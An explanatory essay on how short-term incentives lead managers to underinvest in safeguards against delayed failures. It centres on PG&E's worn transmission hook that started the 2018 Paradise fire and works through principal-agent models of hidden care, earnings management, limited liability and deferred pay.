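# Short-Term Incentives and Underinvestment in Safeguards Against Delayed Failures

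## Why a late failure is easy to neglect

Short-termism, the habit of putting quick results ahead of distant ones, can affect spending on protection. A company, a ministry or a pension board can often spend money now to prevent a failure that would otherwise appear years later, but the people who decide on the spending usually answer for results much sooner. This gives them a reason to spend too little on protection. It is hard to tell how much this incentive matters in practice, because weak protection has several other causes that leave similar evidence.

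### Who pays, who gains, and when

On 8 November 2018, an iron hook broke on a transmission tower in northern California. The hook helped hold up a live power line belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), one of the largest utilities in the United States. The line arced against the steel tower, molten metal fell into dry grass, and the fire destroyed the town of Paradise. The hook had cost 56 cents in 1921, according to Penguin Random House, the publisher of Katherine Blunt's history of the company.

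A new hook cost little, but finding out that the old one needed replacing cost more because someone had to inspect it. The district attorney of Butte County investigated the fire, and The Utility Reform Network (2020), a consumer group, filed the resulting report with California's regulator. The investigators found that PG&E ran two budgets. Customers' rates generally paid for replacing equipment, with a permitted profit on top. The company paid for inspection and maintenance with its own money, so every dollar saved there was potentially a dollar of profit. The finance department sent out monthly reports with overspending in red and underspending in green, and supervisors' bonuses depended partly on keeping to the inspection budget. ABC10's *PG&E knew old power line parts had ‘severe wear’* reports that PG&E admitted this to a federal judge and said it had since stopped.

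So a supervisor who ordered a thorough inspection saw the cost within the month, while the benefit was preventing a fire at some unknown date, probably under somebody else. The district attorney believed that the wear on the hook had been visible for at least 50 years. According to the Los Angeles Times (2019), state investigators found that crews had not climbed the tower since at least 2001 and that replacing the hook in time could have prevented the fire. ABC10 used PG&E's estimate of the rate of wear to calculate that, in about 1984, a part on another of the company's lines had passed the wear limit that called for repair within twelve months. Crews replaced it in 2018, 34 years later, by which time a supervisor who missed the wear in 1984 could have been promoted, changed jobs or retired.

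Other people bore the losses. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Modifying Conditions of Probation* (2020) reports 85 people dead and 18,793 structures burned, and lists an expected $13.5 billion for victims alongside a fine of $3.5 million. The judge wrote that PG&E had skimped on maintenance for years to enlarge dividends, bonuses and political contributions, though this is a characterisation in a probation order and might have been worded more carefully after a trial. Shareholders who sold in time kept the dividends they had collected. Victims took part of their settlement in PG&E shares, so they stood to lose money if the company caused another fire. PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter, but the district attorney charged no individual, partly because it would be almost impossible to prove that someone making a decision in 1995 knew it would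 lead to a catastrophe more than 20 years later.

### Terms

A *safeguard* is anything an organisation buys or does now to make a later failure less likely or less harmful. Climbing the tower would have been one. A *delayed-failure risk* is a risk whose failures appear long after the decision that allowed them, and the *lag* is the time between that decision and when anyone can see the failure. A decision-maker's *horizon* is how far ahead their pay, job or reputation depends on results. A failure is easy to neglect when the lag is longer than the horizon.

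Owners and voters are *principals*, and a manager or official, their *agent*, usually makes these decisions for them. An agent may take less care because the principal cannot see how much care is taken, which economists call *moral hazard*. *Underinvestment* means buying less of a safeguard than would be worth its cost to the principal. Measuring it against the cost to society will often give a different answer, because some of the harm may be an *externality*, meaning that it falls on people outside the organisation that causes it.

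*Limited liability* caps what a person or company can lose, whatever the harm. PG&E reached that cap when the 2018 fire, on top of billions of dollars in liabilities from the year before, pushed it into bankruptcy, as Utility Dive reported. The bankruptcy also led to a dispute over two ways of getting an agent to give more weight to later outcomes. *Deferral* means paying a reward only after a waiting period, and only if no failure has appeared. *Clawback* means taking back a reward already paid when a failure appears. Lawyers for fire victims opposed PG&E's plan for quarterly bonuses, arguing that the company could not recover the money if its equipment started another fire. The bankruptcy judge overruled them, according to Courthouse News.

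### A worked example

Suppose a safeguard costs $10m today and lowers the chance of a $400m loss by 5 percentage points. The expected saving is 0.05 × $400m, or $20m. If the failure comes, it comes T years from now. The organisation discounts at 5% a year, meaning that it treats $1.05 next year as equal to $1 today, so the saving is worth 20/1.05^T in today's millions. Buying makes sense as long as that figure is at least 10. The break-even point is where

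20/1.05^T = 10, which gives T = ln 2 / ln 1.05 ≈ 14.2 years.

Now put a manager in charge who agrees with all of this. The manager has the same estimate of the risk and the same 5% discount rate, and bears some fixed share of both the cost and the saving, but only while in post. Each year the manager has a 20% chance of leaving. The chance of still being there after T years is 0.8^T, and the manager's break-even point is where

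20 × (0.8/1.05)^T = 10, which gives T = ln 2 / ln (1.05/0.8) ≈ 2.5 years.

In the example, the manager does not buy safeguards against failures due between 2.5 and 14.2 years from now, even though they are worth buying and nobody involved is lazy, reckless or misinformed.

The gap comes from the departure rate. Halving that rate to 10% moves the manager's cut-off out to about 4.5 years, but failures in the almost ten years after that are still neglected. At a rate of zero, the manager would decide as the organisation does. The table gives today's value, in millions of dollars, of the same $20m saving. If the value is under 10, the safeguard is not bought.

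| Years until the failure | To the organisation | To a manager with a 20% departure rate | To a manager with a 10% departure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0 | 15.2 | 17.1 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 8.8 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 15.7 | 5.1 | 9.3 |
| 8 | 13.5 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| 14 | 10.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The size of the manager's share does not affect the result, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels. Doubling the manager's stake therefore does not strengthen the incentive to invest in the safeguard if the manager forfeits the stake on leaving. A stake the manager keeps after leaving does strengthen it, which is the argument for deferring pay.

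An annual turnover rate of 20% is too high for chief executives of large American companies, so the 10% column is the better guide for them. PwC's *Today's CEOs* (2026) found that between 10% and 13% of S&P 500 companies appointed a new chief executive each year from 2016 to 2025. A steady 10% rate would produce a median stay of about 6.6 years, with 41% of leavers going within their first five. The actual figures for 2025 are close, though they come from different sets of companies. *H2 2025 Equilar CEO Tracker* (Chen, 2026) found a median of 6.2 years among departing chief executives, and Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026) put the share leaving within five years at nearly 40%.

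However, tenure only roughly indicates a manager's horizon. A PG&E supervisor with a monthly budget report had a horizon much shorter than their career. A manager who cares about their professional reputation, or who must hold shares into retirement, can have a horizon longer than their job.

The example also assumes that the manager gets no credit on the day of purchase. If investors could see that a grid was sound and paid more for the shares, a manager who owned shares would gain from the safeguard at once, and the lag would hardly matter. The example probably depends on this assumption more than any other. Repenning and Sterman (2001) argue for it in the title of their article on process improvement, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. It surely holds better for hooks on remote towers than for things an outsider can count. Formal contract models cover what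 changes when owners judge a manager on early signs or defer the manager's pay.

### Other reasons for weak protection

If delay causes underinvestment, spending on a safeguard should fall as the lag before failure grows, provided the safeguard's cost, the size of the loss and the people who bear it stay the same. The fall should be steepest where decision-makers have short horizons. Five other explanations predict different patterns.

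Most of what burned in Paradise belonged to people outside PG&E. They would have lost just as much if the hook had broken a week after a skipped inspection, so the externality does not depend on the delay. Law can make companies pay for such losses, but companies resist. In 2025 the Eaton fire near Los Angeles killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,400 homes and businesses. County fire officials traced it to an idle tower owned by Southern California Edison, according to *Utility's idle transmission tower caused 2025 Eaton fire that killed 19* (Taxin and Weber, 2026). California holds utilities strictly liable for some fire damage, so they pay without proof of fault. Edison's lawyers argue that this rule does not cover the tower because it had stood unused for so long, according to *Edison Rejects Blame for LA Fire Tied to Tower Idle Since 1971* (Insurance Journal, 2026). If neglect were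 due to externality, data would show it to be as bad for failures a month away as for failures 20 years away. It would also shrink when liability grew stricter, regardless of who was in charge or for how long.

Limited liability works in much the same way. A company with only $150m to lose would count the saving in the example as 0.05 × $150m, or $7.5m, and would refuse to spend $10m even if the failure were due tomorrow. But here the lag does make the problem worse, because it gives the company years to pay out money that victims might later have claimed. The two causes are often hard to separate in practice, though they are distinct in theory.

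Competition can reduce spending on safeguards even when the owner runs the firm, expects to stay for life and would bear the whole loss. If rivals skip the $10m and charge less or reach the market first, the careful firm may go out of business before its safeguard is needed. If this explanation is right, spending on safeguards should drop when rivals arrive and recover when they leave, even if managers' pay and tenure don't change. The explanation looks weak for PG&E's hook, because a federal regulator set the company's transmission rates.

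Ordinary discounting, by contrast, need not be a fault. The organisation in the example rejects the safeguard if the failure is more than 14.2 years away, and that is the right choice given its own preferences. A public body that discounted at 2% would buy the same safeguard against a failure 35 years away. People can disagree about the proper rate, but their disagreement is about the principal's preferences rather than any failure by an agent. If discounting alone explains the neglect, owners who manage their own firms skip the same safeguards as hired managers do, and spending on safeguards follows interest rates more closely than managers' departures.

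The remaining explanation is honest disagreement about the risk. A manager who thinks the safeguard cuts the chance of failure by 2 percentage points instead of 5 values it at $8m and declines it, however long the lag. Petersen reports in *Edison is ordered to assess idle lines* that Edison's idle line last carried power in 1971, and that executives said they had left it standing because they believed they would use it again. If they did believe it, taking down the line would have looked to them like scrapping a useful asset. We can't tell from the fire alone whether they did. It would be a sign of honest disagreement if people with nothing at stake, such as outside engineers or retired staff, were divided over the risk in the same way as the managers. A long lag prolongs such disputes because the evidence that would settle them arrives late, and it also means that managers risk little by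 believing what is convenient.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

The PG&E case cannot be used to separate these causes, because it combined a long lag with harm to outsiders and a company that went bankrupt. It is also famous because the hook broke. Accident investigations in general examine cases where something failed, so they cannot show how often managers with the same incentives bought the safeguard anyway. They are still the best evidence of how a particular safeguard came to be missing, because they reveal emails, budgets and bonus rules that no outsider would otherwise see.

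Researchers can use formal models to work out which conditions produce underinvestment and which remove it, but whether those conditions hold is an empirical question. They can also survey managers about what they would give up to meet a near-term target, though managers may not budget the way they say they would. Experiments come closest to isolating the cause because researchers can change the delay and keep everything else the same, but they usually involve small stakes and delays of weeks instead of decades.

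Company records document many real decisions, so researchers can check whether spending drops just before an earnings announcement or before executives become free to sell their shares. But accounts rarely list safeguards separately, so researchers often have to use cuts in research or maintenance as a proxy. They can apply the same test to public budgets, which are set by officials who answer to voters and leave pension promises and flood defences to their successors. Companies building advanced AI are harder to study. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI as slow to emerge and difficult to assess, so even the length of the lag is uncertain.

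## Models of managers who are judged before the failure appears

Economists have modelled several situations in which a manager, like the one in the worked example, gains too little from buying a safeguard. The employer may be unable to measure care, investors may be unable to see it, or the manager may have too little to lose from the disaster it would have prevented.

### Care that nobody measures

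Firms often pay a fixed wage even when they have a good measure of output, which earlier theory could not explain. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) attributes this to most jobs having several parts. A production worker makes goods but also looks after a machine, and a worker paid by the piece has a reason to run the machine hard and skimp on maintenance.

In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into output, t₁, and into care, t₂. The employer sees only a noisy measure of output, x = t₁ + noise, and pays a linear wage:

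w = αx + β

Here β is a fixed sum and α is the piece rate. Both kinds of effort come out of the same working day, so they share a cost C(t₁, t₂), and more of one makes the other more tiring. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will do some work without a bonus. Otherwise a worker on a fixed wage would take no care, and the employer would have nothing to protect by keeping the piece rate low.

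The employer looks for the α that gives the most value from both tasks, after subtracting the worker's effort and the extra pay needed to make up for an uncertain income. When care leaves no measurable trace, the best rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on output and a little more care. The subscripts on C mark second derivatives of the cost, and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of care the worker drops for each extra unit of effort on output. The denominator equals 1 if the worker does not mind risk (r = 0) or the measure has no noise (σ² = 0). Otherwise it is larger, and the piece rate is closer to zero.

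Suppose an hour spent on output is worth $10 to the firm and an hour spent on care is worth $12. The worker does not mind risk and, on a fixed wage, spends 20 hours a week on each. Each dollar added to the piece rate adds an hour of output and takes away half an hour of care. The best piece rate is $10 − 0.5 × $12, or $4.

| Piece rate | Hours on output | Hours on care | Value of the work | Cost of extra effort to the worker | Net value |
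|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 | $440 | $0 | $440 |
| $4 | 24 | 18 | $456 | $8 | $448 |
| $10 | 30 | 15 | $480 | $50 | $430 |

If care did not matter, the employer should pay the full $10 that an hour of output is worth. In this example care does matter, and a $10 piece rate leaves the two sides together worse off than a flat wage does. If an hour of care were worth $20, the best piece rate would be zero.

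For most of the paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom make the stronger assumption that an hour of work is equally tiring whichever task the worker spends it on. Any positive piece rate then leads the worker to put no effort into care. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract is a flat wage, even if the employer can measure output perfectly.

On this account, the safeguards at risk are those that compete for time or money with something the employer measures. PG&E's bonus for keeping within the inspection budget rewarded saving money much as a piece rate rewards output. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies are to weaken the bonus or to divide the jobs, so that one person does the work that is easy to measure and another, whose pay depends less on performance, does the rest. They also expect stronger incentives where the worker owns the asset and so bears the loss if it is neglected. Fast-food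 chains fit this prediction when the paper was written. Franchisees kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned outlets typically had no explicit bonus on sales or profit.

In this model, a long lag matters mainly because it keeps an employer from measuring care before paying the manager. Managers would neglect care just as much if it were hard to observe for any other reason. If a utility found a reliable way to score the condition of its hooks each year, the neglect should shrink even though the hooks would take just as long to break.

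### Earnings borrowed from next year

A chief executive answers to investors as well as to a board, and investors also have trouble seeing how much care the executive takes. Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) models a company whose earnings have a lasting part, which drifts from year to year, and a one-off part. Investors want to know the lasting part but see only the reported total. The manager can raise this year's total by b by skipping worthwhile spending that outsiders cannot see, but next year's earnings then fall by c(b).

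If shareholders require a return of r, the first dollar of investment the manager skips costs the company 1 + r dollars next year, which leaves its value unchanged. Each further dollar costs more, because the manager must give up better projects. The company is therefore worth most when b, the amount skipped, is zero.

The manager, however, sells a fraction π of their shares at this year's price and keeps the rest. Stein suggests several things π could represent, including the chance of a takeover, a need to issue new shares, or pay that depends on the share price. Investors put a weight a on this year's earnings when they forecast future ones, so an extra dollar today adds a to the forecast for every later year and a/r to the price. The manager keeps borrowing from next year until

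c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] × [1 + πa/r]

The left side is next year's cost of the last dollar borrowed. When π is zero, the right side is 1 + r and the manager borrows nothing. A positive π raises the right side because the manager sells some shares before the borrowed earnings must be repaid, and because the borrowing raises the price of those shares.

With r at 5%, π at 10% and a at 0.1, the right side is 1.40. The manager will give up as much as $1.40 next year for $1 now, so he or she rejects any unseen spending that returns less than 40%, although the owners would accept 5%. If π is 20%, the required return rises to 84%.

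Investors can anticipate this borrowing, so they subtract the amount they expect from reported earnings and arrive at the right price. The manager still has a reason to borrow. If the manager stopped for a year, reported earnings would be lower than investors expected. Investors see only the reported earnings and can't tell restraint from bad news, so with the numbers above they would take $2 off the company's value for every missing dollar. The manager therefore borrows every year just to meet expectations, and the owners lose c(b) − b a year and get nothing for it. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would do better if the manager skipped nothing and investors expected nothing skipped, but a manager facing such trusting investors would gain by cheating them.

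Spending is most at risk when it is hidden in general operating costs. A new factory appears separately in the accounts, so investors would notice if it were cut. Stein's examples of hidden investment are extra staff time for clients and low prices that build a customer base. Spending on inspection, training and routine testing seems similarly hard to see. PG&E's habit of paying for new equipment while saving on inspection fits this pattern, but California's rules on customers' rates encouraged the same behaviour independently of the stock market.

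The problem should be milder in a young company, whose current earnings are a poor guide to its future. When a is zero, the required return in the example drops from 40% to about 17%. The problem should also depend on what the accounts reveal, and Stein gives a suggestive case. Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker, had put more than $28m into small technology firms by the end of 1984, and those firms' losses stayed out of its income statement until an accounting change in 1985. Its new investments in such firms fell from $9.7m in 1984 to $4.5m in 1986, while its in-house research spending, which had always counted against earnings, kept growing faster than sales. This is only one company, and it may have had other reasons for investing less in these firms.

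In Stein's model, the loss from the manager's short-term choice arrives after one year. Managers would probably invest even less in a safeguard against a more distant failure, because they could sell more of their shares before it happened. A manager who sold a tenth of their remaining shares every year would hold about 35% of the original stake after ten years, and would bear only that share of the loss.

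### Steady profits with a small chance of ruin

Some failures are so rare that a manager can skip the safeguard for years and show better results every year. DeMarzo, Livdan and Tchistyi wrote the model in *Risking Other People's Money* with the 2008 financial crisis in mind, when trading divisions had earned bonuses on positions that later ruined their firms. The one-period version of the model is easy to apply to safeguards.

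Suppose a project run safely has a 60% chance of earning $10m and otherwise earns nothing. Skipping a safeguard raises that chance to 65% but adds a 2% chance of losing $100m. On average, this adds $0.5m in profit and $2m in losses, so the company is worse off. The owner can't see the profit directly or tell whether the manager skipped the safeguard, and the manager could hide the profit and gain a personal benefit worth $1m. DeMarzo and colleagues note that the model works equally well if the manager slacks off instead of stealing. Because the manager has limited liability, the owner's harshest punishment after a disaster is to pay the manager nothing.

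In *Corporate Finance Theory Lecture 14*, Vikander (2023) sets out the argument as two conditions. The manager is paid w₁ when the company reports a profit and w₀ when it reports none. The benefit from hiding the profit is λ, gambling raises the chance of profit by ρ, and the chance of disaster is δ.

- To report honestly, the manager needs w₁ ≥ w₀ + λ.
- To play safe, the manager needs δw₀ ≥ ρ(w₁ − w₀), so that the pay at risk in a disaster outweighs the better odds of a bonus.

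Together they give w₀ ≥ λρ/δ. In the example, the owner must pay at least $1m × 0.05/0.02, or $2.5m, even in a year with no profit, and the manager's average pay is $3.1m. An owner who lets the manager gamble can pay $1m in a profitable year and nothing otherwise, an average of $0.65m. That saves $2.45m in pay, while the gamble costs the company only $1.5m on average, so a fully rational owner allows it.

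In general, measuring money in units of the profit and writing D for the loss in a disaster, the owner tolerates the gamble when

λρ(1 − δ)/δ > δD − ρ

Rare disasters are the hardest to deter because δ is in the denominator on the left side. If the chance of disaster falls from 2% to 1% and the loss rises from $100m to $200m, the average loss stays the same, but w₀ has to double to $5m because the manager is half as likely to lose that pay.

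DeMarzo and colleagues then extend the model over time. The manager builds up a stake W in future pay, which grows after good results and shrinks after bad ones. Gambling brings the manager λρ a year, at a yearly risk δ of losing everything, so the manager gambles whenever

W < λρ/δ

In their numerical example, λ is 1, ρ is 2 and δ is 5%, so the threshold is 40. A run of bad luck can push an honest manager below it. The owner could prevent this by not cutting the stake after poor results, but those cuts keep the manager from slacking or stealing. Some gambling therefore remains even under the best possible contract. In a related model, Li and Williams (2022, *Optimal Contracts with Hidden Risk*) show that ordinary performance pay can itself lead a manager to take too much risk.

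Managers would therefore cut safeguards against rare, ruinous failures, especially after a few bad years, and keep precautions against small, frequent ones. A disaster with a 5% chance each year takes 20 years to arrive on average, so in company records this neglect would look much like neglect caused by a long lag. The cause, however, is the cap on the manager's losses, so even a manager who could never leave would gamble if their stake were small enough.

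In the model, some risks also have a cheap remedy. If a building survives an earthquake, the owner learns that the builder did not cut corners. A bonus paid only if the building survives an earthquake would have to be $2.5m in the example, but the owner would pay it only 2% of the time, at an average cost of $50,000. This works when the danger comes from outside and everyone can see that it has struck. It does not work for oil spills, since a year without one may have been luck. The risk from PG&E's hook was closer to that of an oil spill. For such risks, DeMarzo and colleagues rely more on deferred pay, which keeps the manager's stake high.

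### What could lengthen a manager's horizon

Many economists have doubted that listed companies neglect the distant future, because share prices reflect the profits investors expect. In *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons*, Froot, Perold and Stein illustrate the argument with a manufacturer that announces $100m of spending on its plant. The savings begin after two years, but they are worth $300m today. If investors understand the project, the company's value rises by $200m at once, and even a shareholder who sells the next morning benefits. By the same reasoning, buying the $10m safeguard in the earlier worked example would immediately raise the company's value by $3.5m, even though the failure it guards against is eight years away.

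A share price encourages long-term investment only if investors understand the project. Froot and colleagues describe a second company with the same opportunity but less well-informed shareholders. These shareholders see earnings fall by $100m, suspect that the business is in trouble, and may reasonably mark the shares down. An efficient price should therefore lengthen managers' horizons for a sea wall or a new factory, but much less for inspections, which investors find harder to assess. The price can also reflect only the losses that shareholders would bear, so it includes harm to outsiders only as far as the company expects to pay for it.

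Michael Jensen, a leading defender of takeovers, argued in 1986 that share prices usually rise when companies announce investments, so a manager who wants a high price has no reason to cut investment. Stein accepts the evidence but rejects the inference. If managers approve only projects that return more than 40%, each announcement is excellent news, and the price rises because managers have rejected many decent projects. Stein seems right, so price reactions cannot show whether managers underinvest. Jensen's confidence in share prices later faded. ProMarket contrasts his 1984 view, that the market price was the best available estimate of a security's value, with his 2002 criticism of Wall Street's and executives' fixation on earnings.

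In the model in Hellwig's *The Inefficient Markets Hypothesis* (2026), efficient prices are enough to make successive generations of shareholders agree on a single long-run plan. Almost any departure from efficiency breaks that agreement, even with no conflict between managers and owners. Individual companies may then invest too much at first, rather than too little, and their owners may later liquidate sound projects when investors become pessimistic.

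Large shareholders might understand a company in ways that ordinary investors do not. In *Blockholder Trading, Market Efficiency, and Managerial Myopia*, Edmans considers an outside shareholder who owns a large block of shares but cannot give the manager orders. When earnings disappoint, this shareholder has a reason to pay to find out why, and then sells if the company is weak but keeps the shares if it has been investing well. Keeping them somewhat reassures other investors, so the price falls less and the manager has less reason to cut the investment.

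Edmans's result depends on several conditions. The owner must be able to sell easily, because other investors learn nothing from a decision to keep shares that could not have been sold. The block must be big enough to cover the cost of research, because an investor who cannot bet against a company profits from bad news only by selling shares already owned. It must also be small enough for the market to absorb. These conditions are common enough in the United States, and Edmans cites a finding that 96% of companies there have a shareholder with at least 5%. For safeguards, the harder condition to meet is that the information must exist. If, as state investigators found, crews had not climbed the tower since 2001, a shareholder who asked PG&E about the hook would have learned very little.

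The remaining reply is that managers carry their reputations to their next jobs. Fama, in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, argued that the market for managers disciplines them because current results affect their future wages. Bengt Holmstrom later formalized this argument, and Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some of the mathematics without changing the qualitative results. In Holmstrom's model, employers do not know how talented a manager is and judge by output, so the manager works hard to look talented. This produces the right amount of effort only under narrow conditions. The manager must not mind risk and must value future pay as highly as present pay. Talent must also keep changing, because if it is fixed, employers gradually learn it and effort fades.

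Concern for reputation can still motivate a manager to invest in safeguards against delayed failures, provided the manager still has a career to protect when the failure appears and people can trace it back to the decision. These conditions are plausible for a bridge that cracks after three years, but much less so for a hook that wears for decades under a succession of supervisors.

Reputation may even make matters worse when disasters are rare. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* examines fund managers who take hidden risks of large losses to look skilled. In the $100m example, a manager who skips the safeguard every year has about an 82% chance of avoiding a disaster for ten years, and will usually show higher profits than a careful colleague.

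## Models of pay that waits for the outcome

An owner who pays bonuses early will reward careless managers along with careful ones. Waiting helps because failures gradually expose careless work. But managers usually value money paid later less than owners do, so late bonuses are expensive. Economists have modelled how long an owner should wait, and their results also show when a safeguard stops being worth its price.

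### What waiting buys

Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021) model a manager who makes one hidden choice whose consequences appear over time in *Only Time Will Tell*. The owner can base a bonus on anything that has happened by the payment date. The manager discounts future money at a higher rate than the owner. If they were equally patient and neither minded risk, the owner would lose nothing by waiting until every consequence had appeared.

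The value of waiting depends on a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of a given record after careless work with its probability after careful work. Suppose a well-inspected power line has a failure rate of 2% a year and a badly inspected one has a rate of 12%. After one year, 98% of careful managers and 89% of careless ones would still have a clean record, so a clean record would barely help the owner tell them apart. After 11 years, the figures would be 80% and 27%.

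Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2017), in *Only time will tell*, an earlier draft of the article, use this comparison to measure how informative a clean record is at time t:

I(t) = 1 − (chance of a clean record after careless work) / (chance after careful work)

In the example, I is about 0.10 after one year and 0.67 after 11. It never falls, because an owner could always ignore later news.

Suppose that taking care costs the manager $100,000 in extra effort, and let B be today's value of the bonus to a careful manager. A careless manager is less likely to collect the bonus and values it at only B × (1 − I), so carelessness costs the manager B × I. The owner therefore has to set B at $100,000/I or more. The bonus costs the owner more than B, because the owner discounts the delayed payment less heavily. If r is the gap between the two discount rates, the cost in today's money is

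$100,000 × e^(rt) / I(t)

The table uses a gap of 5 percentage points.

| Years until payment | Careful managers with a clean record | Careless managers with a clean record | Value of the bonus to a careful manager | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 89% | $1,051,000 | $1,105,000 |
| 5 | 90% | 55% | $254,000 | $326,000 |
| 11 | 80% | 27% | $150,000 | $260,000 |
| 20 | 67% | 9% | $116,000 | $314,000 |
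| 30 | 55% | 3% | $105,000 | $472,000 |

At first, waiting saves the owner a great deal because a more informative record allows a smaller bonus. After about 11 years, the record improves too slowly to offset the manager's impatience. Hoffmann and colleagues show that the owner should wait until I is growing at exactly the rate r.

It is easy to add a lag to their example. Let d be the amount by which careless work raises the yearly failure rate, and suppose that no failure can appear in the first D years. A clean record is then worthless as evidence until year D, and afterwards

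I(t) = 1 − e^(−d(t − D))

The growth rate of I is d / (e^(d(t − D)) − 1). Setting this equal to r gives the best payment date:

t = D + (1/d) × ln(1 + d/r)

With d at 0.10 and r at 0.05, the owner should pay after 11 years if there is no lag and after 16 years if the lag is five years. The clean record is equally informative on both dates, since I equals d/(d + r), or two-thirds. The bonus is therefore worth $150,000 to the manager in both cases. But the owner has to compensate the manager for waiting five more years, which multiplies the cost by e^(0.05 × 5), or 1.28, and raises it from $260,000 to $334,000.

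Deferral therefore reduces the effect of delay but does not remove it. Suppose the owner discounts at 5% and would gain $1m from careful work if failures could appear at once. An owner who could watch the manager would pay $100,000 immediately, and care would be worth buying for any lag up to 46 years. When care is hidden, the owner's gain shrinks by about 5% for each year of lag while the cost of the bonus grows by about 5%, and the two are equal at a lag of about 13.5 years. For lags between 13.5 and 46 years, the owner goes without a worthwhile safeguard, despite being patient and using the best available contract.

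### Better evidence and better job offers

Owners can sometimes shorten the lag instead of waiting. In the example, an audit that removed the five-year lag would save the owner $74,000. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that an audit has a fixed price, while the cost of waiting grows with the bonus, so audits should be most attractive where bonuses are large. PG&E could probably have learned more about its hook by sending someone up the tower to inspect it than by holding back a supervisor's bonus for decades.

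A record that includes a failure can be better evidence in a manager's favour than a run of successes. The discussion-paper version of *Only Time Will Tell* (Inderst and Opp, 2019) gives an example in which a short-term strategy succeeds half the time in every period. The long-term strategy, which the owner wants, succeeds a third of the time in the first period and five-ninths of the time in the second. A failure followed by a success has a 37% chance under the long-term strategy and a 25% chance under the short-term one, while two successes are more likely under the short-term strategy. The best contract therefore pays a bonus for a failure followed by a success, and nothing for two successes. A PG&E supervisor who overspent on inspections and then had no failures would have had a similar record, but stood to lose part of a bonus for it.

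The 11-year wait also depends on the manager having no attractive alternative. In the example, the bonus leaves a careful manager $50,000 better off after the cost of the effort. If another employer offers more than that, the owner has to raise the total pay, and a larger bonus can motivate the manager even when the evidence is weaker. An outside offer worth $200,000 would require pay worth $300,000, and the required value of I would fall to one-third. Without a lag, the owner could then pay after about four years.

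With a five-year lag, the best contract for this manager pays about 28% of its value immediately, to match the outside offer, and the rest after about 11 years if the record is clean. Paying everything on one date would cost the owner slightly more. A large salary alongside a long-deferred bonus therefore does not necessarily mean that the owners have neglected the long term.

### Rare losses and the size of the company

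The manager of the power line makes one choice, but someone running a refinery or a trading desk has to keep taking care. Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, in *Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (2010), study a manager in this position. Large losses occur at random, but less often while the manager is taking more care. As in the model by DeMarzo and colleagues, the manager has a running balance of promised future pay, and here each large loss reduces it.

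Suppose a company has ten plants. Skimping on safety would be worth $10,000 a year per plant to the manager, or $100,000 in total, and would raise the rate of large losses from 5% to 10% a year. To make skimping unattractive, each loss has to reduce the manager's balance by at least $100,000/0.05, or $2m.

The balance cannot fall below zero, so deterring the manager from skimping at ten plants requires a balance of at least $2m. A manager who starts with $5m has $3m after one loss and $1m after two, which is too little. The owner then shrinks the company to five plants, where skimping is worth only $50,000 a year and a penalty of $1m is enough to deter it. If b is the penalty per plant and w is the balance per plant just before a loss, the company shrinks whenever w is below 2b, and keeps a fraction (w − b)/b of its plants.

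Shrinking gives up profitable plants, so the owner does it only when the balance is too low to support the penalty. The owner also has to delay expansion, because each new plant increases the temptation to skimp. If the manager discounts at 10%, a balance of $3m takes a little over two years without a loss to reach $4m, the level the ten-plant company needs to withstand one more loss without shrinking.

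Unless expansion is very cheap, the company starts growing only when the balance passes a threshold, and the manager receives cash only when it reaches a higher one. Biais and colleagues put growth before pay because growth benefits both sides, whereas paying the manager only costs the owner money. After a loss the payments stop, and if more losses follow, the company stops growing too.

Whether the company grows or shrinks in the long run depends on how fast it can rebuild. If investment is cheap enough to continue all the time, a company that can hardly grow eventually shrinks to nothing. With a 5% loss rate and a manager who discounts at 10%, the ability to grow by about 2% a year is enough for the company to expand indefinitely. It still grows more slowly than it would if the owner could see how much care the manager took.

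An insurer could run much the same scheme. In *Accident Risk, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2008), the company holds the manager's balance as a cash reserve and pays a deductible after each accident. The deductible would be $2m in the ten-plant example, and the insurer covers the remaining loss. Premiums fall as long as there are no accidents and jump after one, and the contract requires the company to shrink if its reserve falls too low.

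These contracts suit losses that are rare but come soon after the lapse in care that caused them. In the model, a loss is evidence about the current manager's care, but the failure of PG&E's hook would not have been. If PG&E had used such a contract, the 2018 fire would have reduced the balance of whoever was in charge that year. To hold earlier managers responsible, the company would have had to keep part of their pay at risk after they left.

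### When the law sets the waiting period

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began to set minimum waiting periods for bankers' bonuses. By 2021, British rules required banks to defer bonuses for three to seven years and allowed clawback for seven to ten. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, a summary by Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp for Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, reports that the rules covered 1,746 employees at Barclays alone.

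In the full paper, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022) examine whether such rules make banks safer. They assume that the bank's owners want too little care. The owners expect the government to rescue the bank's lenders, which makes borrowing cheap and leaves taxpayers with part of the cost of failure. A rule about when bonuses are paid does not change what the owners want, and they can still change the size of the bonus, raise salaries or ask for less care.

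A compulsory wait works like a tax because it makes some contracts more expensive for the owners. It increases care only if it adds more to the cost of running a bank carelessly than to the cost of running it carefully. Suppose owners would normally pay after three years for moderate care and after five years for great care. A four-year minimum raises the cost of moderate care but not of great care, so owners who were nearly indifferent between the two will choose great care.

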